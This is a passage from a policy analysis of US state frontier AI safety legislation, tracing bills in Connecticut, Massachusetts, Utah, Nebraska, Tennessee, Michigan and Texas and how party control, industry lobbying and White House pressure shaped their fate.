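Connecticut's SB 5 is therefore a partial frontier law, and the number of states with full ones remains three. It protects an engineer who reports, for example, that a company is hiding test results showing that its model can help with a biological attack. But the state learns of the danger only if an employee knows about it, works where the law can reach the employer and decides to report it. In the three states with full laws, companies must report serious incidents whether or not an employee comes forward.

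Maroney said of the law, "It is a start, it's not an end point," in an interview that Duball and White quoted, and he most emphasized training residents to compete in an AI economy. Lamont had resisted the earlier bill partly because he worried that a small state acting alone would put off AI businesses. Connecticut has no frontier developer, so his concern was about companies that might come to the state.

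### Massachusetts: California's text, and then something stricter

Massachusetts came closest to enacting a fourth full law. Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat from Andover, filed the original bill, S. 37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), on 17 January 2025. As its title suggests, the bill was partly meant to help the industry. The Legislature summarises it as guardrails for frontier models together with a trust fund for AI innovation.

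A Senate-led committee then produced a new text, S. 2630. The Massachusetts Legislature's official copy shows that it was filed on 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that it reproduces the California law. S. 2630 was still at an early stage in June 2026.

Its substance advanced in July 2026 as part of a much larger economic development bill. Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, had left AI safeguards out of her proposal for that bill. The House passed its version by 148 votes to 2, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). Representative Mark Cusack of Braintree had proposed adding a frontier AI law in Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. The House apparently did not adopt it, because its leaders still had not agreed to any such rules in August.

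The provisions grew stricter in the Senate. The committee's version required safety frameworks but left audits to a commission, which would only consider them, according to a summary in EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senators approved a later version just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). That version made audits compulsory and added a requirement that no state had enacted, under which outside evaluators would regularly judge how dangerous a developer's models are, whatever the developer's own framework says.

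Scott Wisor had wanted evaluations of this kind in Illinois, which settled for checks on compliance. Ryan (2026) explained in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the findings in Massachusetts would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company's work. Accounts of the timing differ. Ryan reports at least one evaluation every 120 days, while Steptoe says developers would update their own risk reports every 180 days, with an outside evaluation within 30 days of each report.

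The proposal split the companies that had agreed on Illinois's law. Anthropic called it the "clearest and strongest" AI legislation in the country. OpenAI objected that the evaluations would delay models useful for cyber defence, and asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. Ryan reported that Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's support for state laws thus extends roughly as far as the Illinois text.

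Massachusetts politicians worry about the industry too, even though the state has none of the largest developers. Healey has been trying to attract AI companies and keep startup founders from leaving. In WAMC's *Mass. officials, pollster weigh how AI regulations will shape midterms* (2026), Senator Paul Mark, a Democrat, said of AI and data centre rules in general that the state should not "put out this red flag" to investors and researchers. The Senate dealt with this concern by pairing rules with money. Its committee version offered $75 million for developing and using AI. In a release on Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*, Finegold praised the package for keeping the state competitive and for its "commonsense guardrails".

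Local pressure also runs in the other direction. Ari Rosenthal, a teacher who co-founded the Massachusetts AI Action Network, has been taking a phone booth around the Boston area that residents can use to call the six legislators negotiating the bill. He told Boston 25 News that the booth had hosted well over 1,000 conversations (*Mass. 'Future Booth' gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*). Finegold appeared at an event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop, where he called AI regulation a federal priority but wanted states to step in, according to Moberg (2026) in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. Healey publicly called for federal rules in September, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails 'Before It's Too Late'* (2026).

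The bill was still with the negotiators in mid-November. They have until 5 January 2027 to agree and get the result through both chambers, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reported that neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November. Attaching the frontier rules to a popular spending bill improved their chances of becoming law, but it also made them easy to trade away, because the six negotiators can drop them in private and the other legislators would then vote on the package as a whole.

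### What Democratic control makes possible

In Massachusetts, the Democratic majority helped Finegold's frontier bill. A committee rewrote his text, the Senate strengthened it, and it became part of a large bill. A legislator in the minority can file the same text but cannot count on this help.

A Democratic majority does not by itself create interest in catastrophic risk, however. Colorado's Democrats focused on discrimination, Washington's on chatbots and deceptive content, and Connecticut's on several subjects at once, all recognisably Democratic causes. Frontier legislation has depended on a particular member deciding to take it up.

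A Democratic legislative majority does not guarantee the governor's support. Polis, Lamont and Healey all hesitated over AI rules, much as Newsom and Hochul had. Governors answer for the whole state's economy, which may make them more cautious than the legislators who write the bills.

Governors can have that caution without a local developer. Lamont and Healey were thinking about companies they hoped to attract or keep, as any governor might. This weakens the suggestion that Illinois could pass a strict law because it had no developer to lose, since Connecticut had none either and settled for whistleblower protection.

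Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats gained full control of six more states, which will allow a better test. If party control causes frontier AI laws, most of those states should pass one within a few sessions. If it only removes an obstacle, laws should appear mainly where a legislator already has a bill and the governor does not object.

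## Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Michigan: bills in states Democrats did not control

If Democratic control only removes an obstacle to frontier laws, legislators in states Democrats do not control should sometimes file such bills and fail to pass them. This happened in Michigan in 2025 and in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee in 2026, where Republicans sponsored frontier bills that did not become law.

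Republicans had full control of government in Utah and Tennessee. Nebraska has a Republican governor and a single-chamber legislature whose members run without party labels, though most of them are Republicans. In Michigan, Republicans led the House while Democrats held the Senate and the governorship. No frontier developer has its headquarters in any of these states.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in January 2026. He had been a sales manager at Google and at Workday, which makes business software, before he took his seat in the Utah House in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. In his first year he wrote a law that requires social media companies to let users take their data and contacts to rival services. A legislator can therefore know the technology industry well without representing a district where it is based.

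In his announcement of the bill, carried in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia said AI experts and child safety groups had given extensive input. He also claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill, but that figure deserves caution because it came from the bill's supporters.

The version of Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) that a House committee adopted closely follows California's SB 53. It had the same compute and revenue thresholds and likewise required a published safety plan, a summary of risk assessments for each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Developers would have sent these reports to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another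 public safety agency.

The penalties matched those in New York's amended law. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill did not require an independent audit, but developers would have had to explain in their plans how they used outside assessors.

Utah's main addition was a second plan, for protecting children. It applied to large frontier developers that ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users, if minors were likely to use it. Suppose such a chatbot urges a 15-year-old to injure herself and she does. The developer would have to report this if a person who did the same would have been acting intentionally or recklessly. A startup that built its own chatbot on the same model would have no such duty, because the bill covered only chatbots run by the large developers.

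### How the bill died

The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved the bill on 27 January by eight votes to none, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill reached the House floor on 5 February, but members "circled" it that day (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). In Utah, this means they postponed the vote and kept the bill on the calendar.

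A week later, on 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent its objection to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Senate. White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo, calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal argument. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over about two weeks, urging him to drop the bill, but had not proposed any changes that would make it acceptable.

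The House never voted on the bill. According to a list of the Legislature's actions from the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks bills, the House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and then filed it among the bills that had not passed. BillTrack50 (2026) dates the filing to 6 March. Broadband Breakfast wrongly reported that the bill died in the Senate, since it never left the House.

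Fiefia said the White House memo had kept his bill from a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Members had already put off the vote a week before the memo, but White House officials had apparently begun talking to Fiefia by then, so their pressure could still have caused the delay. PYMNTS, summarising Politico, says he abandoned the bill under pressure from both the White House and the industry.

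The Legislature remained open to other AI regulation. Bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots were still moving forward after the memo, Utah News Dispatch reported. On 20 February, the House passed another AI bill, HB 438, with 68 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Its Senate sponsor appears to have been Cullimore, who had received the White House memo. Governor Spencer Cox did not side with the White House either, saying that "regulation should be left to the states", the law firm Mintz (2026) reported.

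On 23 June, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate with 69.5 percent of the vote, defeating the sitting senator, Dan McCay. Leading the Future, the political network that had attacked Alex Bores in New York, supported McCay. The result shows that a Republican can sponsor a frontier AI bill, face the industry's money afterwards, and still win a primary. It does not measure support for HB 286, because only one party's voters in one district took part, they had many other reasons to choose between the two men, and McCay had never had to vote on the bill.

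### The executive order and pressure on allies

Federal pressure on the states had begun before the Utah bill. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska's Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium*. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban. They included Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Bill Lee of Tennessee and Utah's Cox, the Nebraska Examiner reported, so the governors of all three Republican states had defended their states' right to pass AI laws, though not necessarily frontier laws. Much of the concern was about losing state rules on sexual images and child abuse.

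President Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. According to CSIS, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so both threats depended on further action by the administration.

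PYMNTS reported that the order discouraged state legislators at first. But by early September 2026 the Justice Department had not brought the lawsuits, and lawmakers had come to see the order as ineffective. It is less clear whether any federal agency withheld money from a state because of its AI laws.

Lawsuits and funding cuts are slow ways to stop a bill that has not passed. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct pressure on Republican allies, in Florida and Utah, as a separate tactic. Such pressure takes only a letter or a phone call. It works best on legislators who, unlike Illinois Democrats, belong to the president's party, need its support and don't want to be seen opposing him.

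Some Republicans resented the pressure. Mintz (2026) described a joint letter in which Republican state lawmakers said they were "deeply concerned" about federal efforts to make Utah and other states abandon such bills. A Missouri Republican told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that a threat to withhold federal funds "makes me want to push back even harder". In June, Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. None of these objections revived HB 286.

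### Nebraska: a frontier bill replaced by a chatbot bill

Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced Nebraska's LB 1083 in January 2026. It included the usual duties for frontier developers and would have required large chatbot providers to have child protection plans and report incidents. Unlike Utah's bill, it would have covered chatbot companies that did not train frontier models. The attorney general could also have updated the definitions of covered companies and models each year, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

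Storer opened the hearing on 9 February by describing two teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. She then discussed weapons, cyberattacks and warnings from AI developers. She argued that Trump's order was aimed only at unconstitutional or onerous laws and left child safety to the states. She said her bill took a "light-touch transparency approach" and could be aligned with federal standards (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026*, 2026).

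Her bill drew support from a conservative coalition, unlike California's bills. The coalition included the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the office of the state's Republican attorney general, along with a paediatrician and a group of parents worried about children's use of media. Most of them spoke mainly about children, and the Catholic Conference said child protection was its main reason for supporting the bill. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which had helped develop the text, was the main outside witness on bioweapons and loss of control. Nobody testified against the bill in person.

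Storer made LB 1083 her priority bill ten days later. On 18 March, the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent her a letter opposing it (CCIA (2026)). On 24 March, the committee replaced the bill's entire text with LB 939, Senator Dave Murman's bill on chatbots with human-like features. The committee's seven-to-none vote was for Murman's text, so it is little evidence of how many members would have supported Storer's. The Legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

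White House officials had also been in touch with Nebraska lawmakers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an April report on Nebraska and Tennessee, quoted sources who described the contact as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. The report did not establish that the White House had asked for Murman's text, which would have been an odd request from opponents of regulation. The text would have required chatbot companies to put users' wellbeing before profit, kept minors away from human-like features, and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident. The committee was evidently willing to impose demanding rules on AI companies, though not the ones Storer had proposed.

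Nebraska did enact a milder chatbot law, from a bill by Senator Eliot Bostar that Google and two business groups had supported. Legislators added it to a bill on agricultural data, which passed with 49 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026). Storer has since proposed a study of AI's risks to public safety and how Nebraska should respond, in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026). Two of the seven senators who had voted to replace her bill's text, Brian Hardin and Brad von Gillern, co-sponsored the resolution, so at least some of those who set her bill aside seem open to returning to the subject.

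### Tennessee: narrowed, passed by one chamber, then dropped

Tennessee legislators filed their bill in both chambers, as HB 1898 and SB 2171. Fifteen of the House bill's 16 sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), and Republican Ken Yager sponsored the Senate version. Like Nebraska's bill, Tennessee's began as a version of the California and New York laws with child safety added.

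Yager told a hearing on 7 April that the White House had called that morning and that he was amending the bill at its suggestion. Axios quoted him as saying that the new version covered "only chatbots" and did not regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer.

Another account, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), suggests that more of the original survived. It described a bill that still contained safety plans for catastrophic risks but defined those risks more narrowly and replaced fuller disclosure with public summaries. The two accounts would be consistent if the bill still mentioned catastrophic risk but applied only to frontier developers that ran chatbots. Either way, it was much weaker than the bill Yager had introduced.

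The Tennessee House passed HB 1898 on 16 April by 94 votes to none. The vote may overstate Republican support for frontier regulation. Members were voting on a narrowed text, and some may have expected their vote to have no effect because the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) marks the Senate bill as dead on 24 April.

White House opposition cannot fully explain this outcome, because the Senate dropped the bill after the White House had helped rewrite it. The industry had also objected, with NetChoice telling senators in March that it strongly opposed the bill (Bos, *Letter of Opposition*, 2026). Tennessee also had a simpler way to protect children. In May it enacted SB 1700, which bars companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could encourage self-harm or violence, among other dangers (Legilist, *SB 1700*, 2026).

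### Michigan: an earlier bill with an audit

Michigan's HB 4668, proposed by a Republican, is the oldest of the four bills and the strictest on audits. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that it resembled the original version of New York's RAISE Act, before Governor Hochul rewrote it, but also required an outside auditor to check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. Illinois Democrats later enacted the same kind of audit requirement.

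The Michigan bill was not close to final approval in June 2026, a year after it first appeared. There is no known White House letter or call about it, and it had made little progress before the administration began pressuring Utah. Republicans controlled the state House, so its leaders could have brought a Republican's bill to a vote without help from Democrats.

| State and bill | Sponsor's party | Origin of the text | Child safety additions | What happened to the frontier duties |
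|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Republican | California's law, with penalties like New York's | Child protection plan for large developers' own chatbots | Died in the House without a floor vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Republican, in a formally nonpartisan legislature | California and New York laws | Plans and incident reports for large chatbot providers | A committee replaced them with chatbot rules, and the bill then died |
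| Tennessee HB 1898 | Republican | California and New York laws | Child protection plan | Cut back after White House comments; the bill passed the House and died in the Senate |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Republican | Original New York bill | None known | Not close to approval in June 2026 |

### What child safety did for the bills

Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* described bills that combined catastrophic risk with child safety. This combination made political sense in Republican states. It brought in parents, churches and family groups who might never have come to a hearing about biological weapons. It also gave sponsors an answer to the White House, which had repeatedly said that states could keep protecting children. Doris told a Tennessee advisory council that the state's bill fell within those exceptions.

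Storer also argued on the merits for joining the two subjects. She said that the models that might cause a catastrophe also power children's chatbots, and that both problems call for companies to disclose how they manage risk. The first point is true of the largest developers' products, but a chatbot can harm a child even if its model is far from the frontier.

The White House rejected HB 286 as a whole, despite the exceptions and the bill's child protection plan. In Nebraska and Tennessee, combining child protection with frontier duties made the frontier duties easier to give up, because legislators could cut back or remove the provisions on catastrophe and still tell their supporters that they were protecting children. Illinois legislators instead left the child protection plan out of SB 315 and kept the duties on catastrophic risk.

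This difference is some of the best evidence for a real party gap. Legislators from both parties filed bills on both subjects, but when they had to choose, Illinois Democrats kept the frontier rules and the Republicans kept the chatbot rules. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to shape the Illinois bill while the White House was pressing Republicans to oppose frontier rules.

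### Republican legislators' views and White House pressure

Utah is the best evidence that a president stopped a bill that Republicans in the state wanted. All eight committee members who voted supported the bill, the governor defended the state's right to regulate, and officials in Washington told the sponsor that he could do nothing to satisfy them. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, defended the bill as measured. But the House has 75 members, and without a floor vote, nobody can tell whether the bill would have passed if the White House had stayed silent.

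Michigan's bill, by contrast, stalled without any known intervention. Tennessee and Nebraska fall somewhere in between. White House officials were involved in both states, but so were the trade associations, and legislators in both had other AI bills they preferred.

Weak support among Republican legislators would explain most of this. Many seem to have liked the idea of making AI companies disclose their safety plans enough to support it when nobody important objected. Few seem to have cared enough to defy a president of their own party, or to spend scarce time on it at the end of a short session. If so, legislators' views and White House pressure both mattered, because support was weak enough that very little pressure could stop the bills.

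Timing also hurt the Republican sponsors. All three of the 2026 bills had died by 24 April, before OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill on 13 May. Illinois Republicans later voted for a bill that the two best-known developers supported. Republicans in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee never had that chance, so the contrast with Illinois may be less partisan than it looks.

### Data centres in Tennessee and Nebraska

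No frontier developer has its headquarters in Tennessee, but xAI trains its models at large data centres in Memphis. If any physical presence of the industry had the same political effect as a headquarters, Tennessee should look somewhat like California, where local people press for a bill and a large employer gives legislators reasons to weaken it.

The first effect is hard to find. In San Francisco, people who worked at AI labs told Scott Wiener over dinner about their worries. A data centre mostly employs people who keep the machines, power and cooling running, and they are less likely than lab staff to know what a new model can do or whether its developer tested it properly. The arguments for Tennessee's bill were about children and national risks, and its text came from other states.

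PYMNTS reports that opposition to data centres has begun to put pressure even on governors who had been friendly to the industry. That opposition may make voters more willing to regulate AI companies in general, but residents who object to a data centre's effect on their electricity bills are not asking AI companies for plans to prevent biological attacks.

The second effect, protecting an employer, is possible but unproven. There is no public sign that xAI lobbied against HB 1898 or that any legislator opposed the bill to protect the Memphis sites. A threat to move those sites would also have been weak, because the duties in these bills depend on a developer's revenue and products. A company that moved its servers to Mississippi but kept serving customers in Tennessee would gain little. It could still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere, and legislators might believe it.

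Nebraska provides a more concrete example of a company citing its local investment in support of a bill. Google's representative began his testimony for Bostar's chatbot bill by mentioning the company's "long history of investing in Nebraska". Bostar's bill became law, and Storer's did not. Tech Nebraska, an industry group, praised Bostar's bill for ensuring that the developers of underlying models would not automatically be liable for what other companies did with them. Google's investment may have made little difference, however, because nobody testified against the bill and the Greater Omaha Chamber, which has more than 3,000 member businesses, also supported it.

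### Filing and passage

These four bills show that legislators also file frontier bills in states that Democrats do not govern and in states where no developer has its headquarters. They are weaker evidence that interest arose independently in each state, because all four sponsors already had a text from California or New York to work from, and the Secure AI Project worked on at least two of the bills. Location can therefore still explain the first bills, in the sense that people in San Francisco produced the ideas that Republicans later borrowed.

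The four failures are weaker evidence about whether such bills can pass than their number suggests. Three of the bills failed within two months of each other, while the administration was actively opposing them, so they are closer to one test than three. The administration's position has also shifted a little. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS.

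Fiefia says he plans to revive his proposal, this time as a senator, but Congress may act first. Broadband Breakfast reports that a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. That would block most of HB 286 but not the parts that protect minors. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the federal bill's two sponsors, says it would let more protective state laws stand. If she is right, Utah could still pass a frontier law, and a floor vote there would finally show how many Republicans support one.

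## Texas: a large AI economy, a different kind of AI law and a change of party

Texas is the only large state outside Democratic control that arguably hosts a frontier developer. A frontier bill there would be strong evidence for the location explanation, but no such bill is known from the 2025 session, the Legislature's last regular one. Texas passed a broad AI law that year, written by a Republican, covering discrimination, manipulation and the government's use of AI. In November 2026, voters gave Democrats the governorship and the state House, but the AI industry's location did not change.

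### What kind of AI industry Texas has

Data centres are the largest part of the Texas industry. National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* reports that 138 of them hold certificates for a state tax exemption, and that the state issued 59 of those certificates in 2026. By April 2026, large users of electricity had asked to connect about 410 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid. That is several times the grid's peak supply, so companies will probably never build most of the projects behind these requests.

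Data centres bring few voters who know much about AI. To qualify for the exemption, an ordinary data centre needs $200 million of investment over five years and 20 well-paid jobs, which is one job for every $10 million. As in Memphis, most of those jobs involve running buildings and machines.

Texas also has a long-established chip industry. Samsung makes chips in Austin and has built a larger plant in nearby Taylor. Texas Instruments is based in Dallas, and AMD, which designs AI processors, has many engineers in Austin. Dell is based outside Austin, and Apple, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have large offices in the area. A frontier law would not apply to the chipmakers, and Google and Meta develop their frontier models mainly elsewhere.

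Texas's claim to a frontier developer rests on Elon Musk's companies. Tesla has its headquarters in Austin and SpaceX in Starbase, near the Mexican border, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. But xAI grew in the San Francisco Bay Area and trains its models in Memphis. OpenAI uses a very large data centre campus in Abilene, in west Texas, but most of its researchers work in San Francisco. Texas therefore has the headquarters of a developer's parent company and a large amount of computing hardware, but no known concentration of the people who build frontier models.

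When the Texas Legislature met in 2025, SpaceX had not yet bought xAI, which was still a separate company based in California. If headquarters determine which states count as hosts, Texas became one only with the purchase, and its Legislature has not held a regular session since.

### From HB 1709 to HB 149

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, near Fort Worth, had championed the state's data privacy law. Just before Christmas 2024, he filed HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which applied to high-risk AI, much like Colorado's 2024 law.

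The bill never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*. In March 2025, Capriglione replaced it with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a much lighter bill of the same name. The House passed the new bill in April, and a Senate committee approved a revised text 11–0 on 21 May, according to the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025). The Senate then passed the bill, and the House gave final approval at the end of May. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

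The table compares the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* with the filed and enacted versions of *H.B. No. 149*, which Capriglione filed.

| Duty or power | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as filed, March 2025 | HB 149 as signed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers, distributors and users of high-risk AI must take reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on intentional discrimination only | The same, with special treatment for insurers and banks |
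| Developer's written report on a system's limits and risks | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | Not required | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Detailed records of training data for generative AI | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Businesses with high-risk systems | Government agencies | Government agencies and health care providers |
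| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government | Banned for government |
| Unlawful sexual deepfakes | Ban on any system capable of making them | Ban on systems built solely for that purpose | Ban on systems built solely for that purpose |
| Consumer's right to appeal a harmful decision and have it explained | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on censoring political views | No | Yes | No |
| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
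| Fine for a correctable violation left uncorrected | $50,000 to $100,000, or more for a banned use | $10,000 to $12,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| State AI council | Could issue rules | Could not issue rules | Advisory |

Some parts of the bill survived. The attorney general enforces the law in every version, and consumers cannot sue under it. Every version also creates a "sandbox", a programme that lets companies test AI products for up to 36 months without meeting some of the usual state requirements. The maximum fine for a single violation stayed at $200,000.

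Suppose a large rental company in Houston buys software that scores rental applicants, and gives the score more weight than any other factor when choosing tenants. Under HB 1709, the software's developer would have had to describe its known limits in writing. The company would have had to tell applicants about the software and assess its effects every year. If the company had reason to believe the software was illegally discriminating against Black applicants, it would have had to stop using the software.

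Under HB 149, the same software is illegal only if someone developed or deployed it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A large gap between Black and white applicants does not by itself prove that intent, and the law does not require anyone to look for such a gap. Other state and federal laws on housing discrimination still apply.

### Who pressed for the cuts

Pressure from technology companies was probably the main reason Capriglione gave up on HB 1709. The Texas Tribune reported that the industry found the bill too broad and burdensome. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) gives the same explanation for his decision to start again. Neither source names a company, so it is unclear whether frontier developers took part or the pressure came mainly from ordinary software firms. Capriglione told IAPP that he had wanted to protect people from the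 biggest harms without being "overburdensome", and that legislators "were listening to industry".

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, publicly objected that discrimination laws already covered AI and that any broader rules should be federal. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) also reported that critics feared the bill could outlaw models like OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is plausible because the bill's deepfake ban applied to any system capable of producing the forbidden images, whatever its developer intended.

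Free-market groups were more concerned about the power of the state. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's free-market Mercatus Center, called HB 1709 an example of Americans copying European regulation out of "institutional momentum". He pointed out that developers modify frontier language models almost monthly, so companies that used them in high-risk systems would constantly have to rewrite their assessments.

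These groups disagreed about the replacement. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative institute in Austin, testified in favour of HB 149. Its representative, David Dunmoyer, said the bill gave the industry the clear rules it had asked for and protection from "a litigious hellscape". Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* still criticised "a creeping expansion of state authority" in HB 149 and two related bills. The final law did more for companies worried about compliance than for opponents of larger government, since The Texas Tribune put its cost at $25 million, with 20 new state employees.

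Advocates of stronger rules had less success. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought even HB 1709 was too weak. The bill covered a decision only if AI was a "substantial factor" in it, whereas an earlier draft had used the term "contributing factor". He warned that a company could escape the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

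### How much the change in Washington mattered

President Trump took office in January 2025, between the two bills, and soon revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. This may have made a demanding state law harder for a Republican to defend. But there is no known White House letter or call about HB 1709 like those that legislators in Utah and Tennessee later received. Ball joined the White House as an AI adviser only in April, after Capriglione had filed the lighter bill.

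The proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation came too late to explain the main cuts. Capriglione told IAPP that he had filed the bill and done most of the work on it before Congress took up the idea. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, thought legislators might have scaled the bill back partly to placate Congress. This could explain some of the later changes, such as the loss of the right to appeal, but it doesn't explain well why they dropped the ban on political censorship, since banning it is a popular cause among conservatives.

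The proposed federal ban did not stop the law either. In his signing message, Governor Abbott wrote that he was signing HB 149 because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". Capriglione opposed the ban. He doubted that Congress could pass something so technical and expected its proposal to cause "thousands of court cases".

Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* took the other side, so Texans on the right disagreed about states' rights as well as about AI. The industry had already forced Capriglione to retreat, and the federal change probably reinforced that retreat and may have made it larger.

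### A "red state model" with no frontier rules

In the autumn of 2024, Capriglione said that he wanted Texas to create "a red state model, that other states can go and look at". He meant to give Republicans an alternative to the AI bills that Democrats were writing. But MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) reports that his first attempt, HB 1709, shared many features with an earlier bill by James Maroney, the Connecticut Democrat behind SB 5, and that Capriglione had worked closely with a group of state legislators led by Maroney.

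HB 149 was more distinctive. It mostly forbids companies to cause certain harms on purpose, while Colorado's first AI law made them look for possible harm in advance. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* found that the two laws used similar language but imposed "drastically different" obligations. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* suggested that the Texas law might guide other Republican states.

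Neither Texas bill had a compute threshold, a definition of catastrophic harm or a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, so Republicans in other states had no frontier-model provisions to copy from Texas. When Republicans in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee wrote frontier bills a year later, they borrowed from California and New York.

HB 149 bans developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging people to harm others or commit crimes. The ban would not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot that helps a terrorist make a dangerous virus, because the developer does not intend the chatbot to encourage terrorism. The law also protects a company from liability when another person uses its system in a forbidden way. The attorney general cannot seek a fine over a system that no one has deployed, which excludes dangerous models that a developer is still testing. A developer could therefore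 obey HB 149 without checking whether its model can help with biological weapons.

Some of the law's supporters liked this limit. Kevin Welch, president of EFF-Austin, a local digital rights group, told The Texas Tribune that he did not think "a Terminator scenario" was yet worth worrying about, and he praised the bill for addressing "real harms". In San Francisco, people from the AI industry had taken their fears about catastrophe to Scott Wiener. One advocate cannot represent a state, but the contrast fits the idea that an industry of data centres, chip plants and branch offices does not produce the same local discussion of catastrophic risk.

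### What the 2025 session says about party and location

Texas Republicans were willing to regulate AI. Besides HB 149, the Legislature sent Abbott about a dozen AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState. They included penalties for sexual deepfakes and for using deepfakes in financial fraud, and limits on using AI to deny medical care. HB 149 also applies to companies based outside Texas if Texans use their products, and New York's and Illinois's laws reach out-of-state companies in the same way. So a general Republican dislike of regulating technology companies cannot explain why Texas had no frontier bill.

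Party control explains the Texas case better if it is taken to affect the type of regulation a state adopts. Texas Republicans accepted rules against deliberate abuse and rules for government agencies, but rejected HB 1709's system of advance assessments for private companies. A frontier law also requires assessments before any harm occurs. But HB 1709's system would have covered thousands of ordinary businesses, while a frontier law would cover only a few very large developers, so opposition to one does not prove that legislators would have opposed the other.

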